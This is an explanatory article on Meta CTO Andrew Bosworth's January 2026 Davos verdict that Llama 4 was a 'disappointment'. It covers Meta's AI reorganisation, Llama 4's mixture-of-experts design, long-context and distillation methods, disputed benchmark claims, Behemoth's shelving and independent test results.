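# Andrew Bosworth's verdict on Llama 4 at Davos, January 2026

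## What Bosworth said at Davos

In January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told the technology reporter Alex Heath that Llama 4 had been a "disappointment". Meta had released Llama 4, a family of language models, in April 2025. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bosworth contrasted Llama 4 with a new model that Meta employees had just begun to use.

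Heath posted the remark on social media on 22 January, and Gairola (2026) reproduced the post in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*, for the financial news site Benzinga. Heath quoted Bosworth as calling the model a "disappointment" and gave two reasons: it "didn't have a point of view", and it "wasn't amazing at anything". Only the three quoted fragments are Bosworth's words, and Heath supplied the "because" that links the verdict to the reasons. There is no particular reason to distrust that link, since Heath also put the whole conversation on YouTube, where anyone can check it. But the post leaves out Heath's questions and the sentences around the fragments, and without them it is hard to tell what Bosworth meant by "point of view".

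Press versions differed slightly from these words. Gairola wrote that Llama 4 "lacked a clear focus" and did not excel in any specific area, and later shortened the second complaint to "wasn't amazing". (According to a note under the article, AI tools helped produce it.) The shortening weakens the claim. A model that "wasn't amazing" might still have clearly outdone its rivals at several tasks, whereas one such task would be enough to refute "wasn't amazing at anything".

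"Lacked a clear focus" is a reasonable guess at what Bosworth meant by a point of view. On that reading, he was complaining that Meta had not decided whom the models were for or what they should do best. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had made a similar complaint two days after the release, writing in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that "a coherent narrative is lacking" and that the release felt "entirely lost". But a model's point of view could also be a recognisable character and manner of answering, like a person's. Bosworth does care about that. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July that people respond strongly to a model's personality. The first reading seems likelier, but Heath's post does not settle which he meant.

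Bosworth said the new model was "really good", according to Gairola. Heath, describing the full interview in *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model*, added that Meta had made the model available internally that month and that Bosworth called the initial feedback "tremendous". The model was Meta's first since the company rebuilt its AI organisation under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Heath also reported that Meta planned to release the model in the first half of 2026 and had not decided whether or how to let outsiders download it.

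Llama 4 was a minor topic in the interview. Meta had just shut three of its virtual-reality game studios and laid off staff at a fourth. The earliest article from the interview, *Why Meta did its big metaverse layoffs* (Heath, 2026), opens with Bosworth's explanation that virtual reality had grown more slowly than Meta hoped. The article dates the interview to Wednesday 21 January. Heath held it before a live audience at Brunswick Home and published the edited transcript for paying subscribers the following week, alongside the YouTube recording.

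### The Reuters briefing

Bosworth spoke at a press briefing on the same Wednesday. Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had formed under Wang in 2025, had delivered its first high-profile models inside the company. "They're basically six months into the work, not quite even," Bosworth said, and he called the models "very good". He added that the technology was unfinished. Speaking of AI development in general, he said that "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" remains before staff or consumers can use a model.

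The accounts of the briefing and the interview agree on the main point, that the lab had something promising and had begun to share it within the company, though Heath wrote of one model and Dastin of several. The Reuters report contains no criticism of Llama 4 from Bosworth. Its sentence about the criticism Llama 4 had faced is Dastin's own background, so the word "disappointment" comes only from the Heath interview.

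Dastin also mentioned two code names from press reports of the previous December: Avocado, a text model, and Mango, a model for images and video. Bosworth confirmed neither and did not specify which models the lab had delivered. Molla, in *Meta says it’s delivered new AI models internally this month*, credited the names to The Wall Street Journal. eWEEK's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* (2026) turned Bosworth's "very good" into a "breakthrough" and a "dramatic turnaround", and gave Avocado and Mango as the names of the lab's projects without saying that he had not confirmed them.

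Bosworth gave a third interview that week, to Ina Fried of Axios. UploadVR's *Meta CTO Explains Layoffs & Strategy Shift* covers what he told Fried about virtual reality, and The Decoder's *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months* reports his remarks on AI from an Axios event. Bosworth thought that each new generation of models brings a smaller improvement on everyday questions, as in the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while specialised uses such as legal analysis and health diagnostics still gain a great deal. This makes the complaint about Llama 4 easier to understand, because if most recent models handle ordinary questions well enough, a generally competent model can disappoint when it doesn't stand out at anything in particular.

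### What "delivered internally" means

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of language and fact, but without further training it continues a user's text when the user wanted a question answered. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward answers that people or automatic checks prefer, and train it to work through problems in steps or use other software. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, credits post-training with a model's "personality", meaning its mix of creativity, resourcefulness and ethical grounding, and considers post-training the skill that sets the leading laboratories apart.

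So a report that a laboratory has "delivered" a model inside the company could refer to a base model, handed to the teams who will refine it, or to a nearly finished assistant that employees use for their daily work. The phrase does not imply a release date, a public test or a comparison with anyone else's model.

Other evidence suggests that the model was still at an early stage in January 2026. According to Williams, the lab had finished pre-training Avocado by the end of December 2025. Soon after Davos, The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* relayed a report from The Information about a memo by Megan Fu, a product manager at the lab. Fu described Avocado as Meta's most capable base model so far and said it had yet to go through post-training. If Bosworth meant Avocado, which would fit the timing, employees were trying a model that still needed post-training,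 the most delicate part of the work.

That makes the Reuters quotation about post-training important, and outlets have read it in different ways. Techzine's *Meta CTO* took "post-training" to mean work done after training is over. Given who was speaking, the term almost certainly had its technical meaning, which is a stage of training. Reports also differ on whether the sentence was about these models in particular. The Decoder presented it that way, while Dastin, who reported from Davos, introduced it as a general remark about how companies develop AI. The difference matters little, because Bosworth also said that the technology was not yet finished, so he was praising an incomplete model either way.

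Bosworth's statements are still in some tension. He told Reuters that post-training makes a model usable even inside the company, yet he told Heath that internal feedback was "tremendous" when staff had had the model for three weeks at most. Both can be true if the lab had done enough post-training for colleagues to try the model out. But early enthusiasm from employees is weak evidence of quality, because they had only just got the model, they worked for the company that made it, and nobody outside could repeat their tests.

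### How close Bosworth was to Llama

Bosworth joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. His official Meta biography, *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, credits him with building the original News Feed, Messenger and Groups. He later ran the advertising and business products, and in 2017 he set up what became Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, which he still heads. Reporting on Meta's organisation suggests that he did not direct the building of Llama, despite his title.

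Heath reported in *Meta head of AI Jerome Pesenti to depart in reorg* that Bosworth announced in 2022 that Meta would break up its central AI group and move the teams into its product divisions. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta hurriedly assembled a new generative AI unit in February 2023. Varnham O'Regan and Huang, in *The Key People Driving Meta’s Generative AI Work*, identified its leader as Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive who soon had 551 people under him. Al-Dahle later announced Llama 4 in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison preserved on his blog.

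Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, sent the memo reorganising these teams in May 2025, seven weeks after the release. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Cox placed the Llama models in a unit called AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The report does not mention Bosworth.

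He was therefore a senior colleague of the people who made Llama 4. He could see the company's plans and results, but he probably didn't make the technical choices. Looking back in July 2026, he spoke as a member of the leadership would about a shared failure, saying "we" throughout and conceding to Kantrowitz that "we weren't focused enough on it". He could speak with authority on whether Llama 4 had met the company's hopes, but the engineers would be better witnesses to exactly how it fell short.

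His interests also affect how far to trust each half of the contrast. He risked little by criticising Llama 4 in January 2026. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* reports that Meta had already dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit responsible for the model, and a poor predecessor made the new model look better. Even so, a company officer has no obvious motive to call its product worse than it was, and outsiders had been making the same judgement for months. His praise for the new model deserves more suspicion, because Meta was due to report quarterly earnings a week after Davos and was asking investors to accept a large rise in spending. The Decoder puts planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion, about 73 percent above the year before.

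If press accounts are broadly right, Bosworth had some cause to be cool about the work of Wang's lab, and he praised it anyway. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025), published in The New York Times in December 2025, described an "us-versus-them mentality" between Wang's recruits and Mark Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. According to Slashdot's summary, *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), Bosworth and Cox wanted the new model to learn from Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with rival models first. According to the same report, Meta asked Bosworth to take $2 billion out of the Reality Labs budget to pay for Wang's team, which Meta disputes. Bosworth's commercial incentive to praise the lab's work still seems stronger than these reasons to be cool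 about it.

Heath has covered Meta for years. He interviewed Zuckerberg while deputy editor of The Verge, a technology news site, and now writes Sources, a newsletter about competition among AI companies. In Davos he interviewed Bosworth and six other technology leaders in front of an audience. Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* lists the others, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

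### From Llama 1 to January 2026

Llama mattered because it was "open-weight", meaning that Meta let anyone download its weights for free and run the model on their own machines. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own computers and sells access. News reports, including Gairola's, often call Llama open source, but the term is loose because the licence carries conditions. According to Interconnects, developers who build on Llama must put "Llama" in the names of their models, commercial users must display the words "Built with Llama", and some uses are prohibited. The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile released its latest flagship model under a licence with no such restrictions. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Llama Does Not Look Good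 4 Anything*, objected that Llama's terms handicap American companies while foreign rivals can ignore them.

Meta released an open model, OPT, in May 2022, nine months before the Llama series began. Sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, and the last column summarizes Lambert's verdicts from Interconnects.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Lambert's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | The basis of the early open chat models |
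| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | The open standard for academic research; some trouble with the chat version |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | The open standard of its time |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Much better post-training; the largest was the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | A weak release for work with images |
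| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 70 | Largely a minor update |

The range of sizes was a large part of the appeal. A hobbyist could run a small Llama on a home computer, and an academic could compare several sizes of nearly the same design to study how language models behave. Lambert argued from this that a family has to be solid in many sizes and settings to become the default open model, but doesn't have to include the best model in the world. By that standard, Bosworth's "amazing at anything" is the wrong test, and Llama 4 fell short because its models needed more memory than most hobbyists and academics have.

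In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the goal with Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bosworth's "disappointment" is easiest to understand in light of that goal, since a model could equal most of its rivals and still fall short of it.

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two versions, Scout and Maverick, while a much larger one, Behemoth, was still in training. Meta called them "our most advanced models yet", Williams recalls, and supported the claim with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, that developers use to compare models. The public reaction was poor. In June Zuckerberg began rebuilding the AI organisation. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, brought in Wang, and had hired more than 50 researchers by August,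 when work started on Avocado. In October it laid off 600 people from the older AI units. When Bosworth reached Davos, Meta had not released Behemoth or any other new language model in the nine months since Llama 4.

### Where people disagree

Few people now defend Llama 4 as the success that Meta announced, but critics disagree about how bad it was. Mowshowitz's title, written nine months earlier, is close to Bosworth's wording. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* argues roughly the opposite, that the models were good but a string of avoidable mistakes spoiled what should have been a strong launch. Lambert took a position between the two. He called the evaluation scores "solid" and expected people to find reliable uses for the models, but doubted that this would be enough against such strong competition. If either of these milder assessments is right, Bosworth's "anything"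 was an overstatement.

Llama 4's test scores are in doubt. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Williams connects this charge to Meta's use of specially tuned versions that differed from the models it released. To show that Llama 4 excelled at a task, one would first have to establish which version was tested.

Explanations for the failure also differ. Lambert, writing within days of the release, blamed slow releases and constant trouble in Meta's generative AI organisation. In his July 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Bosworth said that Llama 3 had used up the research that should have gone into its successor. He did not mention a missing point of view in that interview, though the two explanations he has given are compatible.

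Meta has since released several models under the name Muse, beginning with Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Williams judged that Muse Spark's strong benchmark scores probably overstated its usefulness and that Meta's post-training still trailed that of Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Meta said that a later model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Heath had found it unsettled in January whether Meta would keep giving its models away. In the same week as the Muse Wonder announcement, Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, but kept Muse Wonder closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

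## Meta's case for Llama 4 in 2025

Meta's argument for Llama 4 was mostly about efficiency. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Scout and Maverick could match or beat costlier rivals with far less computing per word produced. The engineering supports a good part of that claim. The superlatives around it are less well supported, and Meta's own figures contradict at least one of them.

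The table combines figures from the launch post and Meta's model card, the technical description released with a model. Microsoft reproduces the card in its catalogue of AI models, under the title *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's context is the amount of text it can process at once.

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
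| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Claimed context, in tokens | 10 million | 1 million | not stated |
| Pre-training data, in tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | not stated separately |

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later paper that collects Meta's specifications, gives the same parameter counts for Scout and Maverick. But Meta's launch post described a training mixture of "more than 30 trillion tokens", which doesn't match the token count for either released model. Perhaps that was the size of the whole data pool, and Scout trained on part of it twice, but Meta did not explain.

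### How a token finds its experts

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises until the model can predict what comes next. Meta's earlier Llama models were "dense", meaning that every token passed through every parameter. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts model. In some of its layers, the engineers replaced one large block of parameters with many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

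Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers. In each expert layer, a small network called the router uses the numbers representing a token to score each of the 128 experts. The token goes to the highest-scoring expert and to a shared expert that processes every token. The layer combines the two results, and another router repeats the scoring at the next expert layer. Any division of labour among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

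Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or about 4 percent. Scout uses 17 billion of its 109 billion, or about 16 percent. Maverick has eight times as many experts, but the extra ones take up storage without adding to the computation for each token.

The computing needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 model used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, so Maverick needs about one twenty-fourth as much computing. It needs about a quarter as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which makes Meta's promise of a lower price believable. The reduced computing can also make answers arrive sooner.

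The design does not save memory, because any token might need any expert and all of them must stay loaded. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so Scout's 109 billion parameters take 218 gigabytes (GB), while Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip Meta had in mind, holds 80. Meta's claim that Scout fits on a single H100 depends on quantization, which means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits each, they take about 55 GB, so the claim is correct. Hugging Face, the site where many developers download open models, announced that 4-bit or 8-bit rounding would fit Scout on one server chip, but at 8 bits it takes 109 GB and needs a chip with more memory than an H100.

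Real 4-bit versions are somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply. Unsloth's *Llama 4 how to run and fine tune* reports that the company left Scout's router, vision layers and some other parts unrounded. Meta ran all its reported tests on 16-bit models, so the published scores don't exactly describe the 4-bit Scout that fits on one chip, though Meta supplied code meant to keep the loss from rounding small.

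This trade-off suits a company that serves millions of people, keeps its servers busy and pays mainly for computing. It suits a hobbyist much less, because Maverick quantized to 4 bits takes 200 GB of memory, compared with 35 GB for Llama 3.3.

### Images, long texts and a larger teacher

Scout and Maverick take in text and images and produce text. Meta trained them on both together from the start, an approach called early fusion, rather than adding vision to a finished text model. A vision encoder turns each image into a series of number lists like those used for words, and the model processes words and image pieces in one sequence. Early fusion lets the model learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, images and video, so that the same parameters handle a chart and a question about it.

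Meta reported good results with up to eight images at a time but vouched for only five in the model card. Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E*, the documentation for a hosted version, sets a maximum of three.

Scout's most striking feature is its context of 10 million tokens, roughly 80 novels, up from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. A model relates tokens through attention. For each token, it scores the earlier ones for relevance, then averages their information, giving most weight to those with high scores. Word order matters, so developers usually build position into the scores. Llama 4 mainly uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. This causes problems with very long texts, because Meta trained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Training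 never included tokens five million places apart, so the scores at that distance may not be sensible.

Meta's solution, which it named iRoPE, interleaves two kinds of layer. Most use rotary embeddings. The others score earlier tokens by content alone, without position information, so a token's distance doesn't affect its score, even if that distance never occurred in training.

Long texts also dilute attention, so Meta separately rescales the attention scores while the model is running. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores. In an invented example, one relevant token scores 12 points above all the rest. It gets about 39 percent of the weight among 256,000 tokens but less than 2 percent among 10 million, because the weights of the irrelevant tokens add up. Multiplying all the scores by 1.3 in this example brings the relevant token back to about 37 percent among 10 million.

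The evidence that this works at 10 million tokens is thin. Meta presented a retrieval test, in which the model must find a fact hidden in a long text, and measurements of how well Scout predicts the next token across 10 million tokens of code. Both tasks are easier than drawing a conclusion from facts scattered through a text. The model card also reports a harder test, in which the model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar book placed in its context. Translating into Kalamang, Scout scored 42.2 with half the book and 39.7 with all of it, so the extra pages did not help. Maverick, with a tenth of Scout's claimed context, scored higher in both cases.

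VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quoted the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, who called the 10-million-token figure "virtual" and predicted mostly poor answers beyond 256,000 tokens. Burkov was right that Meta had trained on no more than 256,000 tokens, a length Meta had published. His prediction does not strictly follow from that, since Meta designed iRoPE to work beyond the training length, but the burden of proof was on Meta.

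Memory also limits Scout's context. An H100 loaded with a 4-bit Scout has about 25 GB left for the model's working record of the conversation. Over 10 million tokens, that is 2.5 kilobytes per token, almost certainly too little for a model with many layers, so buyers were unlikely to get the full 10-million-token context on a single chip. Google's hosted version stops at 1,310,720 tokens.

Meta gave Behemoth much of the credit for the smaller models' quality. In ordinary pre-training a model learns from the one token that actually comes next. In distillation it also learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. If a sentence reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the text alone teaches that Canberra came next. A teacher might put 90 percent on Canberra, 6 percent on Sydney and almost nothing on "banana", so the student also learns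 which errors are near misses. In its general form the quantity that training tries to reduce is

(1 − λ) × (error against the real text) + λ × (difference from the teacher's probabilities),

where λ sets how much the teacher counts. Meta varied that balance during training. For most of the data it trained Maverick alongside Behemoth, so the computing that trained the teacher also supplied the student's targets.

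Scout and Maverick took little compute to run, but making them took a lot once their teacher model, Behemoth, is counted. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of what Llama 3.1's largest version needed for its 15 trillion tokens, a figure given in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis by Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) for the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Behemoth, if it trained on 30 trillion tokens, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, some eight times as many as Scout and Maverick together.

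Meta post-trained the models in three steps: imitation of good example answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems, and finally a light adjustment towards answers that people prefer. Meta had found that too much of the first and last steps limited the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore discarded more than half of its example answers as too easy, and 95 percent for Behemoth. According to Meta, the hardest part of post-training Maverick was balancing its abilities with images, reasoning and conversation.

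### The headline claims

Meta claimed that Scout beat Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the French model Mistral 3.1, "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks". It made the same claim for Maverick against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and claimed that Maverick's results were comparable to DeepSeek v3's on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. The parameter comparison is correct, since DeepSeek v3 uses 37 billion per token and Maverick uses 17 billion, or 46 percent as many. Behemoth, still in training, was supposed to outperform GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

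These comparisons left out the strongest reasoning models. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Behemoth trailed the reasoning models OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The omission was partly excusable, because Meta had no reasoning model of its own yet and described Behemoth as state of the art only among "non-reasoning models". But a customer choosing a model for mathematics had no reason to exclude reasoning models.

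"Best in its class" is similarly weak because Meta never defined the class. Maverick could be the best multimodal model in its class and still only match DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding, because DeepSeek v3 handled only text and so fell outside that class.

Comparing Llama 4 with Meta's earlier models avoids the problem of choosing rivals. Meta published these text scores, in percent, for the finished assistants.

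| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 73.4 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 91.1 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

The scores in Maverick's column are the best argument Meta had. Maverick beat a model that needs 24 times as much computing per token on all four tests, and by more than 20 points on graduate-level science. If those scores are accurate for the model people downloaded, it was a real engineering achievement, regardless of what rivals were doing.

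Scout's scores do not support the claim in Meta's launch post that it was "more powerful than all previous generation Llama models". Llama 3.3 narrowly beat it on programming, and both Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 narrowly beat it on school mathematics. The gap was wider before post-training, when the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat Scout on all five text tests in the model card. Scout was far cheaper to run, however, and could read images, matching Maverick's 94.4 percent on a test of questions about scanned documents.

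Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often. It advertised the model as "steerable", meaning that developers could choose its tone, and suggested instructions that would make it "companionable and confident". If Bosworth's "point of view" meant a character of the model's own, Meta had left much of that to developers.

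Meta wrote that openness was "good for the world", but its licence withheld the rights to these models from people and companies based in the European Union, except for end users of other firms' products.

### Al-Dahle's reply to the critics

Complaints began that weekend. Users posted poor results on coding tasks, and an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training to produce presentable scores. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable. VentureBeat called the post unverified and reported that readers doubted its authenticity.

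Al-Dahle answered on X. He acknowledged "reports of mixed quality across different services" and said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, so outside companies would need several days to get their versions working properly. He denied the claim that Meta had trained on test sets, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He still considered the models a significant advance.

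The explanation about uneven versions is plausible up to a point. Each company that hosts an open model writes or adapts its own software to run it, and Llama 4 had a new routing scheme and an unusual form of attention. While compressing Maverick, Unsloth's engineers found three expert layers that they could not calibrate correctly. But companies fix faulty software, so if this explanation were right, independent scores should have risen within weeks to the level Meta had claimed.

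Al-Dahle's denial was flat, and the only evidence against it at the time was an anonymous post. Meta's LiveCodeBench score slightly supports the denial. The problems date from October 2024 to February 2025, after the August 2024 cutoff for the pre-training data, and Maverick still improved greatly on its predecessors, though the post-training data could be more recent. Al-Dahle did not address another complaint, that the Maverick in Meta's Chatbot Arena comparison was a different version from the one people could download.

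### Zuckerberg's defence

Later that month Zuckerberg defended Llama 4 more fully in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena and that small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were beating it on major benchmarks.

Zuckerberg replied that public benchmarks often measure things that ordinary people do not do with an assistant, and that many are easy to game. Meta had found that optimising for them "led us astray" and did not produce the version that users of its assistant, Meta AI, liked best. It now judged its models mainly by what those users valued. He argued that speed and cost mattered more to them than small gains in intelligence. Reasoning models were better at mathematics and code, but few people chatting on a phone would wait half a minute for an answer when a generally good one could arrive in half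 a second. He expected the most widely used kind of AI to be quick, natural to talk to and able to handle images and sound.

That is a coherent account of whom the models were for, and it doesn't fit well with Bosworth's later complaint that Llama 4 had no point of view, at least if he meant that it lacked focus. In the launch post, however, Meta recommended the models to developers, businesses and people who were just curious, and led with benchmark wins and a 10-million-token context that hardly anyone would need in a chat. Meta may have had a focus internally but failed to build the release around it.

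Outsiders cannot apply Zuckerberg's standard. Patel objected that user value in Meta AI cannot be used to compare Meta's models with other companies' models. Zuckerberg answered that Meta might be able to run rival models to find out, but he gave no results. Meta AI had almost one billion monthly users, but most of the use was inside WhatsApp, which people had installed for other reasons, so the figure does not show that Llama 4 was good.

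He was more specific about DeepSeek. He said Llama 4 was "in the same ballpark" on text with a smaller model, and ahead on images because DeepSeek had no image capability. This is close to the launch post's claim and considerably more modest than "best in class".

Zuckerberg also asked for patience. He said that Scout and Maverick were only "the first version" and that Llama 3 had also improved through a year of further releases. He promised a small model, nicknamed Little Llama, within a few months, a Llama 4 reasoning model "at some point", and Behemoth, which would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". This implied that Meta's existing models were not at the frontier, although three months earlier he had told investors that Llama 4 was meant to lead.

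### What became of Behemoth

Within weeks, in May 2025, Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta was delaying Behemoth, that engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, adds that Meta had already postponed the release to June and now expected it in the autumn or later, though it had never publicly committed to a date.

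In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal performance, and that testing stopped once Meta Superintelligence Labs began work. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that a Meta spokesperson did not dispute the account of Behemoth and said that Meta would keep releasing open models but had never released everything it developed. In August, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*, the Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch.

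Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis attributed the failure partly to two design choices, though their account is informed opinion, since Meta has not published its own. One choice was "chunked" attention. When every token can draw on every earlier one, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Meta reduced this by dividing the text into blocks and, in all but a few layers, relating tokens only within a block. The first token of a block then has no direct access to the sentence before it. A model that reasons at length will cross many such boundaries, and Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem early.

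The other choice was how to route tokens to experts. Ordinary routing sends each token to its best-scoring expert, which can give some experts far more tokens than others. Meta began instead with expert choice, which gives every expert an equal number of tokens, those that score highest for it. With T tokens in a batch, E experts, and K experts per token on average, each expert takes K × T / E tokens. For a batch of 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, that is 8,000 each. This works well in training, but a finished model writes its answer one token at a time, so there is no large batch to select from. Meta switched to ordinary routing partway through training, as developers who start with expert choice commonly do. Patel and colleagues believe the switch left Behemoth clearly worse than if Meta had used ordinary routing throughout.

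They also think that Scout and Maverick escaped some of these flaws, because distillation passed on the teacher's predictions without all of its architecture, but that a disappointing teacher still limited how good its students could be. In its launch post, Meta had credited the teacher for the two models' quality, calling them "our best yet thanks to distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth".

Meta never released Behemoth. In June 2026, Bao's (鲍) article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, still listed it as a model that Meta had delayed and then failed to release. Its reported wins over GPT-4.5 and the others were therefore Meta's own measurements of an unfinished model, and no outsider has been able to repeat them.

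## Whether Llama 4 was best at anything

Outsiders never got to test Behemoth, so they can judge Bosworth's verdict that Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything" only on Scout and Maverick. Independent testers in the spring of 2025 found both models competent at most things but well behind at two important ones, programming and understanding long stories. Llama 4 came closest to the best models at answering questions about very large codebases, reading charts and documents, and giving decent answers cheaply.

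The broadest early comparison came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. The index then used seven tests, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Maverick scored 49 at launch, third in a chart of 16 models that evidently left out the reasoning models. GPT-4o scored 50 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 53. Scout scored 36, level with OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o mini. Neither Llama model had a significant weakness in general reasoning, coding or mathematics. That is a strength, but Bosworth was complaining about roughly this kind of record, in which the models were even but didn't stand out in any area.

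At its release, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on the composite score from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, according to the institute's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

Developers were much harsher than one would expect from these numbers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* that this was "by far the most negative reaction" to a model release he had seen. Some users found the models so poor that they suspected a faulty setup, and in some cases the setup was faulty.

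### Faulty hosting and the scores that rose

In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) describes asking Maverick and Scout on release day to summarise a long online discussion. Maverick did "an OK job". He first ran Scout through a service that routes requests to various hosts, and it repeated "The reason" until it hit the 20,000-token limit. Through a different host, Scout wrote a coherent but very short summary, and he thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's was far better. He suspected a broken installation and was unsure how much to hold the results against Llama 4.

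Engineers soon found specific bugs. Llama 4 computes attention in many parallel units, called heads, and rescales the numbers in each head before scoring tokens for relevance. Early versions of vLLM, free software that many companies use to run open models, wrongly shared one rescaling step across all the heads. Unsloth reports that fixing this raised accuracy on MMLU Pro, the test of exam questions in many subjects, from 68.58 to 71.53 percent. The model was presumably Scout, for which Meta had reported 74.3 percent, so the fix recovered about half of the shortfall.

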